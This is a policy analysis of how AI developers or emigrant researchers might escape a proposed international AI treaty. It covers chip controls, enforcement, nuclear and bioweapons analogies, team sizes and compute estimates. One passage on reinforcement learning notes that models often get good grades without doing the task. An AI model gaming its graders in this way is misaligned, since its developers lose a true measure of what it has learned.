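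American AI companies are already expanding abroad for ordinary business reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI were taking record amounts of office space in London in June 2026 (Constantin, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, 2026). In October, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum on AI safety with its government (Constantin, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, 2026). Anthropic has also hired Google's former head of data-centre construction to deliver capacity in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (TechRadar, *Google's head of data center design has jumped ship to Anthropic*). A discussion published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, suggests that companies might want data centres abroad because they may get them built faster and would be less exposed to political trouble in a single country.

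Leicht thinks a sudden move is impossible but recommends something like this. He wants allied democracies to attract a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business, and thinks Washington might accept this if they presented it as investment in American firms. He also recognizes that a company could have a large presence abroad while still doing all its important work at home. A large training cluster abroad with a copy of the weights would be much more useful to a laboratory that wanted to escape an agreement than a sales office in Singapore.

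American law no longer distinguishes a company that is expanding abroad from one that is leaving. The abandoned Biden rule would have required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, as Redwood notes. Without such a rule, a company that feared an agreement could build up its foreign capacity during the negotiations, which would probably give it years of warning. Once the agreement was in force, the home government could stop further shipments of chips but could not easily retrieve those already abroad. If the chips were in a country that had not joined the agreement, inspectors would also have no right to enter.

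### Staff who leave without the company

Another reader of the post pointed out that employees can move even if their company doesn't. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral and make up much of its staff. Companies in allied countries hire from American laboratories and buy American chips in fairly large quantities, and according to this reader the US government either doesn't object or actively supports it. Imposing chip restrictions or sanctions on such firms would be a major change in US policy.

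The author agreed that staff could probably move abroad, including to foreign companies, but not with the intellectual property, the money or enough chips. The move would therefore probably destroy the old company's lead, or leave the foreign company unable to catch up even with its new staff. The author added that the government could act more easily against a mass exodus than against the present trickle of staff to Mistral.

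This answer is weaker under a ceiling, because emigrants would only have to overtake an industry that has stopped advancing. They might be able to start with published weights and a few thousand chips, and foreign backers could supply money that never passed through an American bank. Redwood's argument is therefore a reason to think that a whole company is unlikely to leave while its home government wants to keep it, but it does not settle what a small group of former employees could achieve.

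## The view that a coalition can contain those who leave

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty (Scher et al.), expects some researchers to leave. In its essay on non-parties, the team argues that a coalition led by the United States and China could still keep them away from the frontier, because a new laboratory needs chips, money, collaborators and a host government, and the coalition could make all of these hard to get. Most of the measures it relies on are in Articles VI, VIII, IX, X and XII of the draft, though in places the team claims more than the articles provide.

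### Denying chips to non-parties

Under Article VI, the treaty's technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to non-parties. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a country that built a chip factory and then withdrew from the treaty could keep making them. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

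The view is plausible because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues put the share of the most advanced processors made by Taiwan's TSMC at around 90%. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory they use. China is building its own supply chain, which is one reason the plan needs China as a member. Taiwan follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts inspections under it without being a party, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for the AI agreement.

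Chip denial would be most effective against a company that wanted to move entirely or equip a foreign subsidiary, since either would require many new chips. Customers in non-party countries could still rent monitored chips in party countries unless the coalition banned this. Chip denial would not affect chips that a non-party already owns. The MIRI team therefore considers it vital that every country with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

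### The do-not-assist rule

Article VIII divides restricted research into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited research. Parties must not assist, encourage or share prohibited research. Forbidden help includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, supplying controlled tools or chips, and arranging collaboration.

The rule is aimed mainly at companies that stay in their home state but move the work abroad. A parent company that paid a foreign subsidiary to do banned research would break the law in its home state, which can seize its assets and prosecute its directors. Researchers who had emigrated would also lose access to investors and former colleagues in the states that have joined the agreement.

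It is less clear that the rule binds the emigrants themselves. The article imposes the duty on parties, which are states, and separately requires each party to prevent prohibited research "by any entity within its jurisdiction". It does not specify whether that jurisdiction covers citizens living abroad. The MIRI team's essay gives the rule a broader reading, in which the duties "travel with people and organizations" and researchers who move to a non-party risk arrest. Each party would then need a criminal law that applied to its citizens abroad. Such laws exist for other offences, but the draft does not clearly require one here. Even with such a law, the home state could arrest an emigrant only if the host country, or another country he travelled to, handed him over.

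### Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers

Under Article IX, each party would assign a national agency to stay in touch with researchers who work close to restricted topics and to punish those who break the rules. American and Chinese officials could also interview people who had worked on restricted research, with the home state watching to prevent misconduct. They could track where these people worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories.

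Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, a number that looks manageable. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart judged that interviews and whistleblower programmes were likely to be effective and had strong precedents, whereas most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development.

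Auditors would make it hard for a company to move a team or its code abroad secretly. Employment checks are among the few measures that could detect individuals before they emigrate, but they can only give warning. The draft does not ban leaving a country, so a researcher who resigns and moves abroad has not yet broken any of its rules. Once he is in a non-party country, interviews continue only if he agrees. The checks would also reveal less if AI systems took over much of the research, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes as likely.

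Whistleblowers could still provide information from inside a non-party. Article X protects employees, contractors, suppliers and others who report violations in good faith, along with their families. It makes non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against such reports, and parties would offer asylum, travel documents and help with the journey. American precedents for this include a 1949 law that admitted up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Whistleblowing works only if someone in the laboratory has doubts and can safely get a message out, and preferably leave too. Payments to informants were also considered, but there was concern that states would see them as bribes to make their citizens betray them.

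### Paid work for former developers

The MIRI team also promises former developers funded positions in safer research. This might persuade some people to stay, and would force a host to pay more for those it recruited. No article of the draft funds these positions, but the commentary cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work.

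The comparison is imperfect because the centre helped scientists whose state had collapsed, while many frontier AI researchers are already rich. They would probably care more about whether the new work was interesting than about pay, and a post in medical AI may not satisfy someone who wants to build the most capable system in the world. The paid posts would probably work best for people who need a salary but would rather not emigrate.

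### Inducements to join

A country that joins the agreement can no longer host those who leave, so recruiting members restricts all three routes. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial applications and own and make AI chips under supervision. Richer members would share costs with poorer ones and give them technical help. The United States and China would do much of the monitoring in the early years, when it costs most. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and some raw materials, and the coalition would ban imports of their AI services.

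The offer has to be worth more to a government than a displaced laboratory would be. That seems likely for a country that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and businesses, and much less likely for one that wants a military advantage over its neighbours. Recruiting the last countries may also be harder. When only a few remain outside the agreement, researchers who want to leave have few places to go, so each remaining host can demand more from them in return for staying out of it. This is an inference from incentives and is not discussed in the paper.

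### Action against a project that continues

If a laboratory carries on despite all this, Article XII allows any party to take "protective actions" on credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. The party does not have to prove the laboratory's intent, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence.

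Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council normally come first. A party may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy the hardware by military force. In an emergency, it may skip the earlier steps. It must publicly state what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the operation to change the host's government or take territory. The other parties agree not to treat a measured action as aggression.

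The Executive Council reviews each action, but the draft does not require its approval beforehand. The council decides by consensus, so it apparently could not find the United States or China at fault without that country's agreement. Smaller parties might find this hard to accept.

Containment depends on finding the laboratory. The MIRI team lists inspections at 24 hours' notice among its tools against non-compliant states, and Article X requires access within that time, but a non-party has never agreed to admit inspectors. The coalition would have to rely on satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Article X encourages parties to help monitor non-parties but does not require them to.

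### An example with fifty researchers

Suppose 50 researchers from American laboratories decide to move to a country outside the agreement. Its government owns 1,000 H100s, which it bought before the agreement, and a wealthy businessman there has offered to pay the researchers.

The employment checks would apply first. Fifty people are about 1% of the technical staff at the leading companies, and 50 separate resignations might attract no attention. But if several of them accepted jobs in the same country within a few months, the American agency would probably notice. It could interview them, warn them about the penalties and offer them paid posts at home, which might persuade some to stay.

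The do-not-assist rule would apply once the rest had left. American and Chinese companies could not sell them equipment or services for the banned work, and former colleagues could not collaborate on it. If the businessman lived in a country that had joined the agreement, or kept his money in one, the authorities there could stop him from funding the laboratory. In this example he lives in the host state, so the laboratory would keep its funding.

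Chip denial would then limit what the researchers could do with the money. At the speeds assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s would exceed the treaty's training limit within two weeks, but a run ten times the size of GPT-4's would take them more than six years, which is probably longer than the chips would last. Chip denial would therefore not prevent a treaty violation, but it would keep the laboratory far below the scale of today's largest runs unless it found much better methods or smuggled in more chips.

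Meanwhile, the coalition would be looking for an informant. If each of the 50 researchers had an independent 2% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With ten researchers, it would be about 18%. The real figures are probably lower, because people who have given up their homes to do this work are unlikely to have many doubts about it, and anyone who reported it would risk their colleagues' freedom as well as their own.

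With good evidence, the coalition could offer the host membership on generous terms and threaten sanctions if it refused. If the host still protected the laboratory, the coalition would probably launch cyberattacks on the cluster, then seize it or bomb it from the air.

Even a successful strike might come too late. If the researchers had already published a much more efficient training method, others could still use it after the coalition destroyed the researchers' chips. The coalition would therefore have to rely mainly on measures that act before the researchers leave or soon after they arrive, and these have the least effect on people who have made up their minds.

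### Can the United States and China act together?

The plan fails if either country stays outside, because that country would be a host with a large stock of chips. If both join but disagree, the Executive Council cannot act. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a treaty, but believe that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and points out that former enemies have formed such coalitions against an urgent common threat.

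The draft also describes a gradual route in six stages, with the treaty taking effect in the fourth. Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents, which resembles a measure in the second stage. They show little sign of moving towards the third, in which they would negotiate limits. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Bessent said in November that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". A common threat could change this, but both governments would have to believe in it at about the same time.

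### What if a great power protects the host?

A small, isolated host would have difficulty resisting pressure from both Washington and Beijing. A host with a powerful protector outside the coalition could resist much more easily, especially if the protector had nuclear weapons. A protector that was also a permanent member of the Security Council could veto any action there.

The MIRI team replies that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. This is a good answer for rich trading countries but a weaker one for governments already under sanctions, as the essay's own example of North Korea illustrates. The team presents the sanctions on North Korea as a model of how the world can respond to a state that builds forbidden weapons. But in their notes to the draft, Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences were not enough to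 make the country stop. Its weapons programme survived with little outside support, and a protected AI laboratory would have more support than that. The laboratory would still need chips, however, which its protector would have to supply from its own stock or smuggle in.

### Restrictions on speech and teaching

A ban on teaching and publishing would affect many people who never meant to leave or build anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They defend this one as necessary to keep the chip limits effective, and say it should be as narrow as possible.

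They point to American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated certain information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in private. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

AI methods would be harder to keep secret than bomb designs, because companies and universities around the world already use them. When security is at risk, the head of the technical body may also change the definition of restricted research immediately, so a lecture could become illegal overnight. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council confirms it. Some researchers with no interest in superintelligence might leave to escape this uncertainty, and a host could recruit some of them.

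### The danger of war

Using force against a host country could start the kind of conflict that an agreement should prevent. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also written at MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt and high if countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Containing non-parties combines the two situations, because members cooperate with one another while threatening everyone else.

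The draft's safeguards reduce this risk among the members. But the promise not to retaliate does not bind the host or its allies, and they may not believe a public statement that the attack has limited aims. The authors would answer that a superintelligence built in the host state would be worse than a limited war. That argument is only as strong as the evidence that the laboratory is close to building one. The draft allows action well before that point, because it treats crossing the training limit as aiming at superintelligence.

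Barnett and Scher add that threats of sabotage keep the peace only while states can see and disrupt each other's projects. Both are easier when frontier training needs many thousands of chips. A project with 1,000 chips might escape notice, and an attacker unsure where the chips were would have to strike more places.

### Better methods and fewer chips

A simple calculation indicates how fast better algorithms could cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, a danger the authors concede. If a laboratory loses a fraction *d* of its chips each year, and better methods let each remaining chip do *g* times as much useful work, its effective computing power changes each year by a factor of

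*g × (1 − d)*

A relocated developer that loses a quarter of its chips each year and cannot replace them can still gain effective computing power if its methods improve fast enough. If they improve threefold a year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, its effective computing power more than doubles annually. It shrinks only if methods improve by less than a third each year.

Progress may be even faster than threefold for a laboratory that is catching up. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis called *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. At that rate, a run that would take 16 chips two years today would take the same chips about twelve days if it started a year from now, provided that someone else had already reached the same level of capability.

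These rates come from a period when thousands of researchers had plenty of chips for experiments and often published their results. If the research ban worked, a laboratory of 50 people would have to make most of its own discoveries with little hardware. If its algorithms improved by 20% a year and it had the same loss of chips, its effective computing power would fall by a tenth each year. Denying chips to a relocated laboratory can therefore hold it back for long only if the research ban also works, both inside the coalition and in most of the countries outside it. The MIRI team warns that containment becomes harder the longer governments wait to form the coalition, because chips and algorithms keep improving.

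## How many people, and what knowledge, a new laboratory would need

Whether 50 emigrants with 1,000 chips could threaten an agreement depends partly on what they know. They could start within months if a dozen people have the important skills and can download the rest, but they would stall if frontier training needs skills spread across a staff of thousands. Nobody has measured this for AI. The closest thing to a measurement comes from nuclear weapons, where researchers have asked how much of the knowledge can be passed on in documents and how much moves only with the people who have it.

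### The evidence from nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designers carry some of their knowledge in their heads and hands, so a country starting afresh has to reinvent some of this tacit knowledge even if it has the drawings. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is what people can put into words or symbols and store in documents or computer files, according to a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*.

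The study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on evidence from the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, and the bomb programmes of other countries.

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Most of the basic physics was known from the start, and much of the extra work was engineering, such as making a gun light enough for a bomber, crucibles that could hold molten plutonium, and explosive castings without cracks or bubbles. In 18 months the laboratory used more than 20,000 castings for test implosions. Some of the growth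 had other causes, such as a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but Oppenheimer's guess was still hundreds of times too low.

The nuclear weapon designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had computer programs of up to a million lines, built on forty years of research. They said the programs explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half. For the rest they used judgement, which they had learned from older colleagues and from seeing their predictions fail in test explosions. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. By one interviewee's count, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

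Other countries found the atomic bomb hard to copy. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, and still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. When the Soviet team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people for his design centre, officials wondered why he wanted so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

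Britain's programme is a better parallel to AI researchers who emigrate, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but none knew how to make a crucible for molten plutonium. Planners in 1944 expected to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952, more than 1,000 people were working on the weapons alone, and copying the bomb took five years. The scientists' experience therefore did not let Britain skip the work, although the team also had less money than the Americans and had left its numerical records behind.

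According to MacKenzie, Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and relevant software from Western companies for its nuclear weapons programme, but by 1991 it still had no practical bomb design. A shortage of skilled people was a major reason. Another was Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which forced the programme to use a harder method of obtaining bomb material.

### Could the skill disappear?

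Skills decay when nobody practises them, and they die out if no new generation learns them by working beside the old one. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that a long enough halt in design, of about two generations, would in a qualified sense uninvent nuclear weapons. A later builder would have the documents and know that a bomb is possible, but would have to rediscover much of the craft.

A ceiling on AI training would create a halt of this kind. Researchers who left ten years after it began would not have trained a frontier model for ten years. But MIRI's draft lets people keep training smaller models, which would preserve many of the same skills, and a coalition can hardly wait two generations for the skills to disappear. A freeze also has an opposite effect that is not apparent from the nuclear case. Experience goes out of date quickly in a fast-moving field, but if the frontier stops,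 the experience of the people who built it stays current, and a host could still use it years later.

### Objections to the nuclear evidence

The designers had a reason to exaggerate the role of judgement. A ban on nuclear tests threatened their work, and they had a good argument against it if only experienced people with regular tests could keep the weapons reliable. MacKenzie answers that the minority of designers who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. A stronger objection is that the interviewees mostly worked on compact modern weapons with little margin for error, and crude weapons tolerate more mistakes. The national programmes also had to produce their own plutonium or uranium, so their length is weak evidence of how hard design is. And some of what the physicists lacked may just have been textbook knowledge from metallurgy or engineering.

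By contrast, three of the four countries known to have followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb made the step faster than it had. Knowing that something works, and roughly how, saves a follower from trying every approach. A relocated AI laboratory would have this advantage until it reached the frontier.

The best evidence that a small team could be enough comes from an experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory, described in documents that the National Security Archive (2025) published. In 1964 Livermore asked two young physicists with new doctorates to design a bomb from open literature alone. A third later replaced one of them. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a plutonium implosion design detailed enough for a machine shop to build from. A senior designer told them it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima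 bomb.

But the physicists only had to design the bomb. Under the plan, their imaginary country already had explosives plants and workshops, and would pay the salaries of several hundred people each year. The physicists could also use Livermore's computers, and their supervisor placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Livermore made them communicate with their supervisors only in writing, because they could have learned from an expert's raised eyebrow that they were on the wrong track. Someone who has worked at a frontier AI laboratory has had years of such hints about which approaches fail.

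The experiment is consistent with the history of Los Alamos. Three good people could produce the design, but turning a design into a weapon took a large organisation. The number of people a new AI laboratory would need depends on how much of its work resembles designing the weapon rather than casting the explosives.

### Why bioweapons knowledge moved badly

Biology is an extreme case of knowledge that stays with people. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s with leading virologists from Novosibirsk. The virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from specialists at another Soviet facility. American scientists, who had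 no such teachers when they started, told her they needed about two decades.

Ouagrham-Gormley found that biological weapons are hard to make partly because microbes react to humidity, water and handling in ways that scientists often cannot measure or describe. Skill with one microbe also helps little with the next, so a programme that fails with one and switches to another has to begin again. She also found that experts underestimate the difficulty. A Russian scientist told her that terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon, but he changed his mind when she asked him to go through the steps.

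Experts alone are not enough. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that management and the organisation of work could help or hinder a programme whatever expertise it had gathered, and that this was true of small programmes like South Africa's as well as large ones. Secrecy added to the difficulty by limiting who could talk to whom. An AI laboratory would have the same problem if it were hiding from a coalition, but not if it worked openly under a host's protection.

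These cases provide no number that can be applied to AI. *Bioweapons proliferation* finds that existing ideas of tacit knowledge are insufficient even for assessing the spread of weapons, where scholars have applied them most.

### Where AI differs

A laboratory with a perfect copy of a model's weights can run the model the same day if it has the chips, whereas a country with a perfect drawing of a bomb still has to cast the metal. Two bombs built to the same design may also differ because a supplier or a worker has changed, and American designers had to judge whether each difference mattered. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so they don't raise this problem. Training code can be copied just as exactly, although someone may have to adapt it to a different cluster.

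AI researchers also find out sooner than bomb designers did whether they are right. Bomb designers had few test explosions, and each one destroyed the instruments closest to it. An AI researcher can train a small model overnight, score it, change one setting and try again the next day, so an inexperienced team can replace some judgement with trial and error.

This works less well at full size. Some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and a failed large run can waste months. The earlier estimate of eight months for a run of GPT-4's size on 1,000 H100s assumes a low-precision number format and half the chips' theoretical speed. In the more common 16-bit format, at about 40% of theoretical speed, the same run would take more than a year and a half, so a small laboratory would have time for very few mistakes. Experience therefore matters most to a group with few chips,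 and a successful coalition would keep any group that left short of chips.

Having the weights also doesn't show anyone how to make the next model, because the weights are the result of training and contain no record of what the developer tried and abandoned.

### What papers leave out

Developers publish the outline of their methods but keep much of the detail secret. Data preparation is probably the best-guarded part. Before training, a team has to collect text, remove duplicates and low-quality text, decide how much code or mathematics to include, and often generate artificial examples. Researchers who emigrate can remember which choices helped, but they would have to rebuild or steal the data itself.

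Large runs can also become unstable. When Google trained its PaLM model in 2022, the error rate jumped on about twenty occasions. Each time, the engineers went back roughly 100 steps and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. This worked, although the same batches caused no trouble when used at another point in training. Like the craft knowledge the bomb designers described, it was a remedy without a full explanation. But Google published it, so any newcomer can now use it. DeepSeek later reported that it trained its V3 model without having to go back at all. This barrier has fallen since 2022, at least for teams that follow known designs.

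Running the cluster is a separate skill. While training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. Somebody has to write software that detects a failure, replaces the machine and resumes the run. But if failures are proportional to the number of chips, a laboratory with 1,000 H100s would have only about one every two days, which a few competent engineers could handle.

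In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. This requires environments, which consist of the tasks, the tools for doing them, and a program that grades the result. Models often find ways to get a good grade without doing the task. Writing thousands of environments that make this difficult is slow, and published papers usually describe the learning algorithm in far more detail than the environments.

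Emigrating researchers would also bring knowledge of failed experiments. Companies publish what worked, so a newcomer who reads only the papers will use computing time on ideas that several laboratories have already tried without success. An emigrant who remembers those failures can save the new laboratory from repeating them. This may be the most useful knowledge on this list for an emigrant to bring, and customs officers cannot find it because it is carried in memory.

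One person rarely knows all five areas well. Two or three experienced people for each would make a core of 10 to 15. This estimate rests on a guess about how specialised the work is, but it fits the size of several founding teams.

### Teams that started afresh

Since 2021, several companies with no model of their own have tried to build one near the frontier. The figures below run to the end of 2025, are rounded, and come mostly from the companies' own announcements.

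| Team and start | Early staff | First competitive model | Known compute | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2021 | Seven co-founders from OpenAI | Claude, March 2023, after about two years | Undisclosed | Behind GPT-4, which came out the same day |
| Mistral, April 2023 | Three founders from Meta and Google DeepMind | Mistral Large, February 2024, after ten months | Undisclosed | Still behind GPT-4, then 11 months old |
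| xAI, public launch July 2023 | 12, including Elon Musk | Grok-1, November 2023, after four months; Grok 3, February 2025, after 19 | At least 100,000 Nvidia chips for Grok 3 | Grok-1 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; Grok 3 close to the frontier |
| DeepSeek, mid-2023 | Unclear; about 200 named contributors to V3 | V3 and R1, around the turn of 2025, after some 18 months | 2,048 H800 chips for V3's final run | R1 level with OpenAI's o1, a few months after it |
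| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | Three founders; about ten staff by September | None public by the end of 2025 | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines, February 2025 | About 30 | None of its own by the end of 2025 | Undisclosed | Unknown |

Four of the six produced a respectable model within two years, and two of those came close to the frontier. The companies hired quickly, so the size of their founding teams understates how many people this took. At xAI, for example, the twelve founders built Grok 3 with the help of later hires. DeepSeek also had a head start, since the hedge fund behind it had bought thousands of chips before the company existed.

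DeepSeek is the most useful case for judging an emigrant laboratory, because it got furthest with a modest number of chips. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each word fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. At the usual six operations per parameter per fragment, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit in MIRI's draft. A team of about 200 can therefore break the limit and produce an excellent model. It is harder to tell from the table whether 50 people could do the same, because no team that small in the table published a frontier model.

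The two most recent companies show that famous researchers and a great deal of money do not guarantee quick results, or at least public ones. Safe Superintelligence said from the start that it would not release products before building superintelligence, so its lack of public results may be little evidence of slow progress. Thinking Machines first sold a service for adapting other developers' models.

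All six had legal access to chips and could recruit openly and take investors' money. A laboratory under sanctions might have none of these advantages. The table also leaves out most of the failures. Inflection raised more than a billion dollars and trained capable models, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff. A team that gives up before releasing anything may leave no public trace, so the true success rate of new laboratories is probably lower than four in six.

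### Can AI systems replace the missing staff?

If AI systems do part of the research, a laboratory needs fewer people. The leading companies say AI systems already do some of this work. Anthropic published a post called *When AI Builds Itself* in June 2026, and in July OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on the models does not mention this contribution. Companies that sell AI also have an interest in making such claims.

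Some of this has independent support. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which AI agents beat human experts at improving the training of small language models, or at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In all of these experiments, a program could score each attempt, so the agents could keep trying until the score improved.

They then tested research without such a score. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, further credit for chips, and the open web. The papers' original authors graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six.

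The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They proposed sensible ideas, close to those of the original authors, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

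Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with newer models, which might do better. But the pattern fits the nuclear evidence well. The agents could do work that can be specified and checked, but they lacked a sense of what is worth trying, which bomb designers took five or ten years to acquire.

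For a relocated laboratory, this means that agents can replace engineers more easily than experienced researchers. A simple formula shows how much that could save. If a laboratory needs *N* people without AI help, a share *e* of their work is engineering, and agents let each engineer do the work of *k*, then it needs

*N × (1 − e + e / k)*

If two thirds of the work done by DeepSeek's 200 people is engineering, and agents make each engineer four times as productive, a laboratory doing the same work would need 100 people. It would still need 67 if agents did all the engineering. The two-thirds share and the fourfold gain are both guesses, and the calculation ignores the time that smaller groups save on coordination. But it shows why automating only the engineering cannot shrink a laboratory to a handful of people. That limit would no longer apply if agents also learned to choose experiments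 well.

A laboratory that is catching up would gain more from AI agents than one at the frontier, because most of its work is getting known methods to run. Once it caught up, it would need new ideas, which the agents in the test were worst at producing.

### Would a group abroad have such systems?

A new laboratory would probably have good AI agents, though not the best. The agents in the main test used Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's service, and a company can cut off its customers within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A do-not-assist rule would require companies to cut off a laboratory doing banned research. The laboratory might hide behind false customers for a while, but a provider could learn to look for heavy use for AI training research.

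The laboratory could still run models with published weights. A ceiling would stop the parties' best models from improving, so the gap between those models and the ones the emigrants can download might stay the same for years. If somebody brought stolen weights with them, there might be no gap.

Agents need chips to run on, and a laboratory with only 1,000 chips would have to divert some from its training runs. Money would be less of a problem. Each of the two main runs used less than half of its $3,000 model budget, which excluded the cost of experiments, so even a poor laboratory could try many ideas if it had someone who could tell which results to believe.

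### The smallest viable team

The number of people needed depends on what the laboratory is trying to do. The core of 10 to 15 experienced people might be enough to break a limit like 10^24 FLOP with known methods, because they would be copying work that others have described in detail and could start from published weights. Passing the frontier and continuing to advance would require original research with few chips, and none of the cases here puts a reliable upper limit on how many people that would take.

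A laboratory trying to reach a frozen frontier within two or three years would need roughly 50 to 200 technical staff. The upper figure is about the size of the team that built DeepSeek's V3. The lower figure is slightly below what the formula gives when agents do all the engineering, because it assumes the laboratory starts from published weights and skips some of DeepSeek's work. The full range is 1% to 4% of the technical staff at the leading AI companies.

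The range assumes that the group includes the experienced core, with recent knowledge of all five areas that papers leave out. It also assumes several thousand working chips, a host that provides power and security, AI agents at least as good as those in the 2026 test, and the freedom to recruit and work openly. If the laboratory had to hide, or if the core came from only one or two specialities, 200 people might not be enough.

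## States that might host a displaced laboratory

Fifty to two hundred researchers with the right experience could try to reach the level of AI capability at which the agreement had frozen development, if a government outside the agreement took them in. That government would have to find them chips and electricity, pay for both if the researchers' own backers could not, protect the site from spies, hackers and missiles, and issue residence permits. It would also have to withstand pressure from the coalition for as long as the work lasted. Permits would be the easiest of these to provide, while chips would be much harder because American companies design most of the best ones, and American export rules still apply to them after they have left the country.

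### How many chips are enough

The figures that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s imply about 10^15 useful operations a second from each chip. If speed rises in exact proportion to the number of chips (ideal scaling), a run takes

*time in seconds = total FLOP / (number of chips × 10^15)*

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That much computation would take about two months on 100,000 H100s. The table applies the same formula to some real stocks of chips, counting a GB300, a newer Nvidia chip, as two and a half H100s and a GH200 as one.

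| Chips | Whose they are | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | Anyone's, under the draft treaty | 2 years | 990 years |
| 1,000 H100s | The small laboratory imagined earlier | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,752 GH200s | Alps, Switzerland's public supercomputer | 26 hours | 18 months |
| 35,000 GB300s | The amount the US approved in 2025 for each of two Gulf companies | 3 hours | 66 days |
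| 100,000 H100s | A hypothetical large cluster | 3 hours | 58 days |

Real runs take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Both the waiting and the number of failures tend to grow with the cluster. At the rate Meta recorded on its 16,384 chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every half hour. In the more common 16-bit format, which is slower, 100,000 H100s would need almost five months for a run of Grok 4's size.

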